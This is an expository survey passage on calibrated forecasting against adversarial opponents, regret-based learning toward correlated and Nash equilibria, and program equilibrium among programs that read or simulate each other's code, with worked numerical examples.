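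### Why the forecaster has to randomize

If the forecaster follows a fixed rule that turns each history into a single forecast, an imaginary opponent who controls the weather can use the same trick as Nachbar's opponent. This opponent, called the rainmaker in the literature, makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, which keeps the calibration error at 0.5 per day or more.

Dawid showed that a Bayesian forecaster, whose forecasts all come from one initial probability distribution, must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. He thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some distribution would keep the forecaster calibrated whatever the weather did. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) ruled this out with a rainmaker who responds to each forecast by setting the chance of rain, but not whether it rains. If the forecast x is at most 1/2, the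 chance is x + 1/2, and if x is higher, the chance is 1 − x. A forecast of 20% leads to a 70% chance of rain, and a forecast of 70% leads to a 30% chance. No forecast equals the chance it leads to, so any forecast that the forecaster keeps repeating turns out wrong.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomizes can make its calibration error as small as it likes for any sequence of weather. An opponent who controls the weather may know the forecasting procedure and the full history, so it can work out the probability of each forecast today. But it must choose today's weather before it sees which forecast the forecaster has drawn. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper without review because they thought the result couldn't be true. The paper was published seven years after the technical report.

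### Repairing the record

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a procedure simple enough to carry out by hand. Suppose all forecasts are multiples of 10%. For each one, the forecaster tracks a gap, which is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number implied by the forecast. A positive gap means it rained more often than forecast.

If some forecast has a gap of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a positive gap and the higher with a negative one. Such a pair exists because the gap at 0% can't be negative and the gap at 100% can't be positive, so the sign must change somewhere in between. The forecaster then chooses between the two at random, with odds that make the gaps cancel on average.

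For example, suppose the gap is +1 at 40% and −2 at 50%. The forecaster announces 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3, which makes the expected gap 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0. The table shows how the gap at the announced forecast changes.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster announces 40% | from 1 to 1.6 | from 1 to 0.6 |
| Forecaster announces 50% | from −2 to −1.5 | from −2 to −2.5 |

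The sum of the squared gaps starts at 1 + 4 = 5. Rain raises it if the forecaster has drawn 40% and lowers it if the forecaster has drawn 50%, and a dry day does the reverse. On average, the sum rises to 5.46 if it rains and to 5.32 if it doesn't. A rainmaker who saw the forecast first could choose whichever weather increases the sum and raise the average to 6.79. The advantage of seeing the forecast grows with the gaps. If they were 100 and −200, the sum would rise on average by about 14 if the rainmaker chose the weather before seeing the forecast and by about 147 if it chose afterward.

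Most of that remaining 14 comes from the distance between 40% and 50%, so using more closely spaced forecasts reduces it. Foster and Hart prove that a variant of this procedure, which uses the average error of each forecast instead of the total gap, has a long-run calibration error of at most half the spacing. When forecasts are multiples of 10%, that limit is 0.05 per day.

This forecaster never estimates the chance of rain. Foster and Hart suggest calling the method "backcasting", because it only makes past errors tend to cancel. If the rainmaker decides each day's weather with certainty, the true probability of rain is always 0 or 1, and a forecast near 45% is wrong by about a half every day. The forecaster still ends up calibrated, because calibration compares forecasts with how often it rains over many days, not with the probability on any one day. So the result doesn't contradict the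 theorems showing that players can't learn each other's exact probabilities.

### How fast the error can fall

Hart's own 1995 proof shows how many days are enough. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it would know the chance of rain each day and could round that chance to the nearest of N evenly spaced forecasts. Rounding would add at most 1/(2N) to the error per day, and luck would add at most ½√(N/T) on average over T days. With N = 10 and T = 1,000, these limits are 0.05 each, for a total of 0.1.

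The forecaster doesn't know its opponent's strategy, but by von Neumann's minimax theorem it doesn't need to. In a game with finitely many strategies, if a player can guarantee some expected payoff when it knows its opponent's mixed strategy, it also has a single mixed strategy that guarantees the same payoff without that knowledge. Some randomized procedure therefore guarantees an expected error of at most 1/N per day after N³ days. This bound reaches 10% after a thousand days and 1% after a million.

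The total error over T days grows no faster than T to the power 2/3. No one improved that exponent for more than two decades. The lower bound comes from supposing that the rainmaker tosses a fair coin every day to decide whether it rains. A forecaster who always announces 50% then has a total error equal to the difference between the number of rainy days and T/2. This is typically of the order of √T, so the exponent can't be below 1/2.

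Raising this lower bound is difficult because a forecaster can cancel earlier errors with forecasts it knows to be false. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) gives an example in which the rainmaker tosses a coin for a third of the time, makes it rain every day for another third, then keeps it dry. Suppose the forecaster announces 50% for the first 100 days and it rains on 45 of them, five fewer than forecast. When the constant rain begins, the forecaster can announce 50% for ten more days to close this gap, then switch to 100%.

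Qiao and Valiant's rainmaker counters this by changing the chance of rain to make past errors harder to cover up. If it has rained on more than half of the days forecast at 50%, the rainmaker moves the chance to 3/4, so that further forecasts of 50% would add to the error. Once the total error is large, the rainmaker fixes the weather for all remaining days so that the forecaster can't reduce it. This strategy raised the exponent in the lower bound to 0.528.

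They analysed the contest through a board game, which *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) later modified. One player points to an empty cell in a row, and the other puts a plus or a minus there. The second player may first remove any minuses to the left of that cell and any pluses to its right. The cells correspond to forecasts from low to high, and a plus marks a forecast that too much rain has followed. When the current chance of rain is lower than that forecast, the forecaster can repeat the forecast to reduce the excess, which corresponds to removing a plus on the right. Dagan and colleagues proved that the second player can keep the number of surviving signs well below the number of cells, so a forecaster can achieve an exponent slightly below 2/3. They also raised the lower bound to 0.54389, using a rainmaker who never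 looks at the forecasts.

Their proof relied on the minimax theorem, so it didn't supply an efficient procedure. Zhang (2026) found one in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson (2026) proved the first explicit upper bound on the exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. The best possible exponent therefore lies between about 0.544 and 0.663. Over a million days, ignoring constant factors, these two exponents give total errors of about 1,800 and 9,500, or 0.2% and 1% per day.

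### Calibrated forecasts that say nothing

Suppose it rains every day in the first half of the year and never in the second. Dagan and colleagues point out that a forecaster who announces a 100% chance of rain every day in the first half and 0% in the second is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who announces 50% all year. Only the first forecaster helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

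Measures such as the Brier score can distinguish between two calibrated forecasters. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If it rains on alternate days, a forecaster who sees the pattern scores 0 and one who always announces 50% scores 0.25 (Foster and Hart, 2023).

Forecasts can also be held to stricter standards than overall calibration. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, prove that a forecaster who randomizes can pass any set of statistical tests given in advance. One test could require the forecasts to be calibrated on even-numbered days alone. If it rained every other day, a forecaster who always announced 50% would fail that test. But the forecaster has to know the tests, and a rainmaker can use a pattern that none of them covers.

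If forecasts are calibrated, a decision maker can take them at face value. Foster and Hart describe a traveller in an unfamiliar city who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 70%. With calibrated forecasts, the traveller doesn't need to study the city's past forecasts to learn what 70% means there. Players in a repeated game can use calibrated forecasts of each other's moves in the same way.

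### Correlated equilibrium

If two players always respond optimally to calibrated forecasts of each other, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, but not necessarily a Nash equilibrium. The following version of Chicken shows the difference.

| | Counterpart swerves | Counterpart goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Agent goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player goes straight and gets 7, while the other swerves and gets 2. In the third, each player swerves with probability 2/3, which gives each an expected payoff of about 4.67 and leads to a crash one time in nine.

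Now suppose an umpire picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only its own part. A player told to go straight knows the other will swerve, so it gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by swerving. A player told to swerve knows the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving then earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and going straight earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Neither player gains by disobeying, and each averages (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5.

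A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions under which no player gains by departing from the action drawn for it. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' draws are independent. The umpire's plan gives the two players 10 in total, whereas no Nash equilibrium gives them more than about 9.33, so choosing among the Nash equilibria by coin toss can't match it either.

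### How calibrated players get there

Foster and Vohra (1997) showed in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* that repeated play can replace the umpire. Each player makes calibrated forecasts of the other's moves, plays the best action for the current round given its forecast, and breaks ties by a fixed rule. The frequencies of the joint actions then approach the set of correlated equilibria.

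The proof covers the rounds in which a player took a particular action, such as swerving in Chicken. In each of these rounds, swerving was a best response to the forecast, so the forecast probability of the counterpart swerving was at most 2/3. Suppose the forecast was 50% in a hundred of these rounds and 60% in another hundred. By calibration, the counterpart swerved in about 50 of the first hundred and 60 of the second, or about 55% overall. This average can't exceed 2/3 because none of the forecasts did, so swerving was also a best response to how often the counterpart actually swerved in those rounds.

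The same step works in any finite game. If an action is a best response to each of several beliefs, it is also a best response to any average of them, because expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities. So for each action a player takes in a non-negligible share of rounds, no other action would have earned noticeably more on average in those rounds. When this holds for both players, the record of play looks as if an umpire had drawn the actions and told each player which one to take, and neither player could gain noticeably by disobeying.

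The theorem depends on its fixed rule for breaking ties. Foster and Vohra describe two players of Matching Pennies who each forecast 50% every round, so both actions look equally good to them. Both players choose tails in odd rounds and heads in even ones. Their forecasts are calibrated, but the coins always match, so the mismatcher loses every round. With a fixed tie-breaking rule, a player who always forecast 50% would always make the same move, and the other player's 50% forecast would no longer be calibrated. In the only correlated equilibrium of Matching Pennies, both players flip fair coins, so calibrated players who meet the theorem's conditions end up playing each pair of moves in about a quarter of the rounds.

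In Chicken, the theorem doesn't determine which correlated equilibrium will result, and play may drift among them without settling. Foster and Vohra also prove a converse for almost every game, that any correlated equilibrium can be the limit of play for some pair of calibrated forecasting rules. Calibration alone therefore can't ensure a Nash equilibrium. But calibration doesn't require a grain of truth, as the beliefs in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem do. Each player can keep its own forecasts calibrated whatever the other does.

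### Learning from regret instead of forecasts

A player can also try directly to keep its swap regret low, which is the property the proof uses. Swap regret is the most the player could have gained over all past rounds by replacing its actions according to a fixed rule, such as going straight every time it swerved. If every player's average swap regret per round goes to zero, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

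*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) shows that players' joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if they all follow a method that uses no forecasts, only each player's own past payoffs and the moves it has seen. After each round, a player calculates how much better each alternative to its last action would have done in all the rounds when it took that action. It switches to an alternative with a probability proportional to this regret and otherwise repeats its last action. Suppose that a Chicken player has just swerved for the 60th time in 100 rounds, and that its counterpart also swerved in 48 of those 60. Swerving earned the player 6 in each of the 48 rounds and 2 in each of the other 12, a total of 312. Going straight would have earned 7 in each of the 48 and nothing in the other 12, a total of 336. The regret is 24,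 or 0.24 per round played. If the method divides this by 20, the player goes straight in the next round with a probability of 1.2%.

Low regret is easier to achieve than calibration. With a fixed number of actions, the best methods keep total swap regret over T rounds to the order of √T, while the lower bound for total calibration error is higher. To reach any fixed level of average swap regret, older methods needed a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of actions. Algorithms from 2023 need a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of actions.

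### Forecasts that everyone can see

Foster and Vohra's forecaster has to hide its random draw only because ordinary calibration treats 49.9% and 50% as unrelated forecasts. If a forecaster always announces 50% and it rains half the time, its error is zero. Ji and Gu (2026) point out in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that adding a different tiny amount to each forecast puts every day in its own group, which raises the error to about half the number of days.

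Smooth calibration avoids this by pooling nearby forecasts, with weights that fall gradually with distance. Against the rainmaker who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, a forecaster can alternate between 49.9% and 50%. It then rains on half the days, and because the two forecasts are almost the same, the smooth calibration error is very small. Under ordinary calibration, which scores the two forecasts separately, the error would be about a half every day.

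Foster and Hart show that a deterministic forecaster can achieve a smoothed form of calibration, which pools nearby forecasts, against any opponent. The pooled gap between outcomes and forecasts changes continuously as the forecast moves from 0% to 100%. If the gap is positive at 0% and negative at 100%, it must be zero somewhere in between, and the forecaster announces that point. Otherwise, announcing 0% or 100% can only improve the record. The guarantee holds even if the opponent sees the forecast before acting, which Foster and Hart call leakiness.

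We now know how fast this error grows, up to constant factors. Over T days, an explicit deterministic rule from 2025 stays within a total distance of 2√T + 1 from a perfectly calibrated sequence of forecasts. Over a million days, that means changing its forecasts by an average of at most about 0.2 percentage points would make them perfectly calibrated. In November 2026, Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can improve on the order of √T, using ideas that came partly from the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

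In Ji and Gu's proof, the rainmaker makes rain more likely when it has rained more than forecast, and less likely when it has rained less. Tossing fair coins wouldn't be enough, because a forecaster could offset its past errors by moving slightly away from 50%. To cancel an excess of rain against Ji and Gu's rainmaker, the forecaster must announce even more than the raised chance. If it does this often, its high forecasts turn out too high and its low forecasts too low, which smooth calibration detects. If it doesn't, the excess or shortfall grows until the rainmaker fixes the weather to preserve it.

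### From public forecasts to Nash equilibrium

Since players can see a smoothly calibrated forecast before they move, they can all respond to the same one. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, proved that the frequencies of play then approach a mixture of Nash equilibria. Foster and Hart have a version with a short proof:

1. Before each round, a deterministic procedure announces a forecast of every player's mixed strategy.
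2. Each player responds with a mixed strategy that is nearly optimal against the forecast for the others and that changes continuously with it.
3. Similar forecasts therefore lead to similar behaviour. If the players' behaviour differed noticeably from some forecast that came up often, it would differ in the same way each time, and the forecasts would not be calibrated.
4. In nearly every round, then, the players do approximately what the forecast says. Their strategies are nearly optimal responses to that forecast, so they form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

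Each player needs to know only their own payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem on uncoupled players doesn't rule this out, because it covers smooth adjustments that depend only on the current strategies, while these forecasts depend on the whole history.

| | Private randomized forecasts | Public deterministic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of calibration | ordinary | smooth |
| May an opponent see the forecast before moving? | no | yes |
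| Do the players need the same forecast? | no | yes |
| What approaches equilibrium | frequencies over all rounds | behaviour in nearly every round |
| Kind of equilibrium | correlated | Nash |

Like the shared reflective oracle, the public forecast is a fixed point that every player responds to, and a different forecasting procedure could lead the same players to a different equilibrium. But an ordinary program can compute the forecast to any desired accuracy, because it only has to handle the record of play, not every program that might consult it. The players still have to agree on the procedure before they start.

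### Playing against a known learner

A guarantee about forecasts or regret doesn't stop a counterpart from exploiting how a player learns. In *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis study an "optimizer" that knows the learner's rule and payoffs and plans ahead. One of their learners uses multiplicative weights, a common rule that plays each action with probability proportional to exp(ηU), where U is the total the action would have earned against the optimizer's past moves and η controls how fast the learner reacts.

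Suppose the learner is the mismatcher in Matching Pennies, with η = 0.1. It starts with a fair coin, and the matcher plays heads. Tails would have earned the learner 1 and heads −1, so in the next round the learner plays tails with probability 55%. The matcher knows this and also plays tails, for an expected gain of 0.1. The learner's totals for heads and tails are now equal again, so the matcher can repeat the same two moves. It gains an average of about 0.05 per round, or 50 over a thousand rounds, in a game where it should break even.

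The learner can limit the damage by choosing η well. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the learner has m actions, bounds proved by Assos and colleagues imply that in T rounds of a zero-sum game the optimizer can gain at most ln(m)/η + ηT/2 more than the value of the game. For two actions and a thousand rounds, this limit is about 57 if η is 0.1 and about 37 if η is 0.037. If the learner chooses η to suit the number of rounds, its extra loss per round goes to zero as the game gets longer.

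In games that are not zero-sum, the loss per round may not disappear. The benchmark there is the Stackelberg value, which the optimizer could get by committing to a strategy and letting the learner respond optimally. Assos and colleagues report earlier results that in some games an optimizer can beat this value by a fixed amount per round against multiplicative weights and similar rules. A learner is protected from this if and only if its average swap regret goes to zero. Assos and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the optimizer's most profitable plan against a learner that responds optimally to the optimizer's past moves.

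The Stackelberg value can be bad for the learner. If the counterpart in Chicken goes straight every time, a calibrated learner soon forecasts this with near certainty and swerves. The learner then gets 2 per round and the counterpart gets 7. The learner's forecasts are accurate and it has no regret, because swerving was the best response to everything the counterpart did.

Regret also leaves out how the counterpart would have reacted to different moves. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who responds optimally to its forecast for the current round always defects. Against the grim strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, it earns 1 in every round after the first instead of the 3 it would earn by always cooperating. Its forecasts are soon correct every time, and it has no regret because defecting was always better against the moves the counterpart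 actually made. To see the mistake, the player would have to predict how the counterpart would respond to each move it could make, which neither calibration nor low regret requires.

### What happens without feedback

All of these methods correct for errors in past forecasts, so the players have to meet many times and see what happened after each round. The number of rounds needed grows quickly with the number of possible outcomes. In Hart's argument, the possible forecasts for two outcomes lie on a line, and reducing the error to 10% takes about 10³ rounds. Forecasts for five actions need a four-dimensional grid, which raises the number to about 10⁶ by the same reasoning.

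Extra rounds don't help a forecaster that never learns the outcomes. Suppose it must make T forecasts without seeing any weather. If it rains every day, its total error is the sum of 1 − p over all its forecasts p. If it never rains, the error is the sum of p. These two totals add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, and the same holds on average if the forecaster randomizes. Always announcing 50% gives an error of exactly T/2, so two agents who never observe each other's choices can't use any of these methods to guarantee a smaller error.

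## How can programs that read each other's code stop simulating each other?

Agents who meet only once cannot learn from each other's past choices, but a program may be able to read its counterpart's source code instead. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and returns an action. Binmore used the same setting to ask whether one program could respond optimally to every counterpart. Researchers who study program games have the more modest aim of finding particular programs that form an equilibrium, so that no player could gain by submitting a different one.

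### Comparing files

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. It never runs the other program, so it always halts. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out that two papers from the 1980s and Rubinstein's book had already described this program.

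In any game, a player's minimum payoff is the lowest that the other players can hold it to if they all try to punish it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, it is 1. Tennenholtz also proved that file comparison can make any combination of payoffs an equilibrium of the program game if the players could produce it by choosing independently and each gets at least its minimum. For example, A's program might cooperate 60% of the time and B's all the time, as long as each finds the expected file. A then averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 and B averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. B has no reason to switch, because A's program would defect against any other file, leaving B with at most 1.

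In the podcast episode *49* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld has mixed feelings about results like this because they allow many bad outcomes along with the good ones. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, adds that having more equilibria to choose from makes it harder for players to settle on the same one.

File comparison is also fragile. If one programmer writes "if the files are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if the files differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", the two programs defect against each other. A single extra space has the same effect. Programmers who can talk beforehand can agree on a file, but those who work separately are unlikely to write the same one.

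### Running the counterpart

A more flexible program would respond to what its counterpart does, regardless of how the counterpart is written. The obvious way to do this is to run the counterpart and copy its result. In the pseudocode below, `other(Copier)` means "run the other program with Copier as its counterpart".

```
Copier(other):
    return other(Copier)
```

Copier works well against a program that always cooperates or always defects. It also works if one player submits Copier first and the other sees it before choosing a program, because the second player then does best by cooperating. But two Copiers run each other forever, so neither returns an action.

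Theorists often rule out endless simulation by assuming that the programs halt. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, for instance, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) admit only sets of programs that all halt against one another. A programmer, however, needs a way to make the program halt.

### Counting down

One remedy is for each program to pass a counter to any simulation it runs, lowering it by one each time, and to return a default action when the counter reaches zero.

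```
LimitedCopier(other, n):
    if n = 0: return default
    return other(LimitedCopier, n − 1)
```

Suppose two of these programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma and both start from 10. Each begins a chain of ten nested runs. The last run returns the default, and every earlier run copies it, so both programs cooperate if the default is to cooperate and defect if it is to defect.

If the defaults differ, the outcome depends on whether the starting number is odd or even. Suppose A defaults to cooperating and B to defecting. From 10, A's chain of runs ends with A and B's ends with B, so each plays its own default and B exploits A. From 9, each chain ends with the other program, so each plays the other's default and A exploits B.

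Even two LimitedCopier programs that cooperate by default are not in equilibrium. If the real game starts with n at 10, every simulation runs with n at 9 or lower. One player can therefore gain by submitting a program that defects when n is 10 and cooperates when n is lower. LimitedCopier simulates this program with n at 9, where it cooperates, so LimitedCopier cooperates too, while the real program defects and gets 5. Cooperation fails in the same way in a repeated game whose length both players know, because nobody can punish a defection in the last round.

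In Matching Pennies, the program that simulates more deeply wins. In this example, the default action is heads, the matcher copies the action it finds, and the mismatcher reverses it. Each entry in the table follows from the other player's entry one column to the left.

| Number passed to the program | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays | heads | heads | tails | tails | heads |
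| Mismatcher plays | heads | tails | tails | heads | heads |

If the matcher starts from 4 and the mismatcher from 3, the matcher's first nested run is an exact copy of the mismatcher's real run. The matcher finds that the mismatcher plays heads, so it plays heads and wins. If the mismatcher starts from 4 and the matcher from 3, the mismatcher finds that the matcher plays tails, so it plays heads and wins. A program with a longer lead can win in the same way by running its opponent from the opponent's own starting number. If both start from the same number, the matcher wins when the number is even and the mismatcher wins when it is odd. At most one player can simulate more deeply than the other, just as at most one can have the larger computing budget.

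The countdown also fails if the counterpart ignores the number it receives and always runs LimitedCopier from 10. Each run of LimitedCopier then runs the counterpart, which starts LimitedCopier from 10 again, so the count never reaches zero.

A program can limit how long it simulates its counterpart. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes a program that runs its counterpart for up to a second and defects if it gets no answer. When it meets a copy of itself, each nested run starts its own one-second limit. The outermost limit expires first, so both copies defect. Cooperating after a timeout would be worse, because a counterpart could stall for more than a second and then defect. A commenter on the post suggests giving each program a fixed allowance of steps, part of which it can pass on to the programs it runs. This would guarantee that the simulations end,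 but a program whose allowance ran out would still need a default choice.

### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaced the countdown with a small chance of stopping at every level.

```
GroundedCopier(other):
    with probability ε: return cooperate
    otherwise: return other(GroundedCopier)
```

When two of these programs meet, each nested run has probability ε of ending the chain. The chain is longer than n runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹, which approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The run that ends the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it, so both programs always cooperate.

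If ε is 0.05, the average number of nested runs is (1 − 0.05)/0.05 = 19. The chance of more than 100 is 0.95¹⁰¹, or about 0.6%. The two programs don't need the same ε or the same text. Only one of them has to stop at random, since the plain Copier halts against GroundedCopier.

Whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on ε. Suppose a player submits some other program, which cooperates with probability c when it faces GroundedCopier. GroundedCopier then cooperates with probability

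q = ε + (1 − ε)c.

The simulated run of the other program and its real run receive the same input, so c is the same in both. They toss separate coins, so the two real actions are independent. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player who switched expects

3cq + 5(1 − c)q + (1 − c)(1 − q) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)c − (1 − ε)c².

At c = 1 this equals 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. The payoff is concave in c, so c = 1 is the best choice exactly when the slope there, (3 − 5ε) − 2(1 − ε) = 1 − 3ε, is not negative. Two copies of GroundedCopier are therefore in equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3.

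Occasional defection can earn more than constant cooperation because GroundedCopier sometimes cooperates without checking the other program. When ε is 0.4, a program that cooperates five times out of six earns about 3.02, compared with 3 for one that always cooperates. A program that always defects earns 1 + 4ε, which is more than 3 only if ε is above 1/2, so comparing cooperation only with constant defection would give the wrong limit on ε.

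A smaller ε gives better protection against defectors but makes the chains longer.

| ε | Average nested runs | Chance of more than 100 | GroundedCopier's payoff against constant defection | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | almost 0 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.002% | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.6% | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 36% | 0.99 | 1.04 |

Most of this computation only passes the same answer back and forth. Oesterheld suggests in the podcast that a clever compiler could recognize this pattern, draw the length of the chain at random, and skip the simulations.

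Random stopping works where the countdown fails because a program can't detect whether its run is real or simulated. If it could read a clock or count the runs it is nested inside, it could cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat. Stopping at once corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and copying the opponent's simulated move to a later round. He shows how to turn any repeated-game strategy that looks only at the last move into a program for a single game.

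In Matching Pennies, this method comes close to the mixed equilibrium. Each program plays heads with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs its counterpart. The matcher then copies the counterpart's action, and the mismatcher reverses it. If the matcher plays heads with probability p and the mismatcher with probability q, then p = 0.05 + 0.95q and q = 0.05 + 0.95(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.526 and q ≈ 0.501. Neither player could gain more than about 0.001 per game by submitting a different program.

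### Should it exploit a program that always cooperates?

GroundedCopier cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn 5 by defecting. Filan finds this disappointing because some players in real tournaments submit careless programs. Oesterheld replies that a strategic opponent could use such a program as bait. The opponent could draw its program at random from a list in which the first program always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A program that defects against the first would lose the cooperation of the second.

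Recognizing an unconditional cooperator is also difficult. A program would need to know whether its counterpart would cooperate even if the program itself defected. Running the counterpart against a program that always defects does not establish this, because the counterpart can read its opponent's code and may treat a program that always defects differently from one that is only considering defection. A program that tries to prove facts about its counterpart's code can express the question more directly, but this approach has its own difficulties.

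### Three or more players

With three players, a program seems to need two simulations, one for each of the others. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* why this fails. Suppose each run stops at once with probability ε and otherwise starts both simulations. If ε is 0.05, each run starts an average of 1.9 others, which leads to about 600 runs at the tenth level alone. A run finishes if it stops at once or if both of its simulations finish, so the probability h that it ever finishes satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h². Here h is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε), or about 5%.

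Simulating one other player is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. In a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player who cooperates adds 1 to everyone's payoff, and each player who defects keeps 2. If every program simulates one of the others at random and copies it, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for any ε up to 1/3. One simulation isn't enough in another game, where player 1 can punish a defector only by transferring points from player 2 to player 3 or the other way round. If player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3, so it doesn't know whom to punish.

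Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program looks for the first number below ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before the first one below ε, so the program treats its choice as the fourth round of an imaginary repeated game. To work out the third round, it runs all the programs, including itself, with the first number removed. Removing two numbers gives the second round, and removing three gives the first, where the sequence starts with 0.02 and the programs act without simulating anything. All the simulations stop at the same number, so they can't multiply forever.

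Many of these runs are duplicates. If the programs repeat them all, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs halt with probability 1. If they store and reuse results, each round needs only one run per player, and the expected time is finite.

Programs that can read the whole imaginary history can use strategies such as grim. They can't identify the real round, so they can't save their defections for the end. Cooper and colleagues prove that with a small enough ε, these programs can reach any combination of payoffs that gives every player more than the payoff the others could hold that player to. This includes correlated plans like the umpire's in Chicken.

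The players have to agree on the random sequence and on how to use it. Filan objects that the world contains many public sources of random numbers and many ways to read them. Oesterheld replies that programs using different values of ε still halt but no longer play one well-defined repeated game, so the theorem about payoffs doesn't apply. The programs also have to punish any player that uses private random numbers, because the others can't reproduce its draws.

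### What simulation cannot enforce without shared randomness

Without a shared random sequence, each program runs its simulations with its own random numbers, so the simulations play out differently. One program may simulate a third player defecting and respond with punishment, while another simulates everyone cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that this doesn't matter when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. In other games, the lack of a shared sequence can make cooperation impossible to enforce.

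A two-player example shows that a single simulation may not be enough to secure cooperation. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending it doubles it to $6, and player 2 can then keep everything or return $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 returns $4. If player 2 keeps everything with probability q, it receives the money with probability 1 − q, and its average payoff is (1 − q)(2 + 4q). For q = 1/4 this is $2.25, more than the $2 it gets by always returning $4. Player 2 gains because its program can return $4 in the simulation and then keep everything in the real run.

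Player 1 can fix this by running player 2's program twice and sending the money only if both runs return $4. Player 2's average payoff becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is highest at q = 0. The programs halt because player 2's program can return $4 without simulating anyone.

Extra simulations don't always help. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, three pirates have 30 pieces of gold. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can instead defect and take 14, leaving nothing for those who cooperated. If more than one defects, only the first two in numerical order get 14. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two do, all three get 9 whatever the third does, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

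Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, and uses its random numbers so that every round of a given simulation shows the same choice. Pirates 2 and 3 each detect the defection independently with probability 3/4. If they hire lawyers whenever they detect it, both do so with probability 9/16. Pirate 1 then averages 14 − 5 × 9/16 ≈ 11.19 when it defects and 10 − 9/16 ≈ 9.44 when it cooperates, or 10.75 overall. If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 it would get from full cooperation.

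Cooper and colleagues prove that programs need shared randomness to sustain full cooperation here if they learn about each other only through simulation and halt whatever the others choose. The proof assigns each program a random level, the depth of the simulations it runs. A program can see only what the others do at lower levels.

1. Let s be the highest level that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 1 could defect whenever it is at level s or above.
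2. Defecting gains pirate 1 an extra 4 if the others don't both hire lawyers, while two lawyers cost it 1 whether it defects or not. To deter it, pirate 2 must detect the defection with probability at least 3/4, which requires pirate 2 to reach level s + 1 at least that often.
3. Pirate 2 could then defect at level s + 1 or above. By the same calculation, deterring it requires pirate 1 to reach level s + 2 with probability at least 3/4.
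4. But s was the highest level that pirate 1 reached that often, so this is a contradiction.

Tennenholtz's method supports full cooperation among the pirates, because each program can check the others' files and hire a lawyer if one is wrong. The players can have this wider range of equilibria only if they agree on the files in advance. Programs that simulate each other can handle differences in code, but they can't enforce as much.

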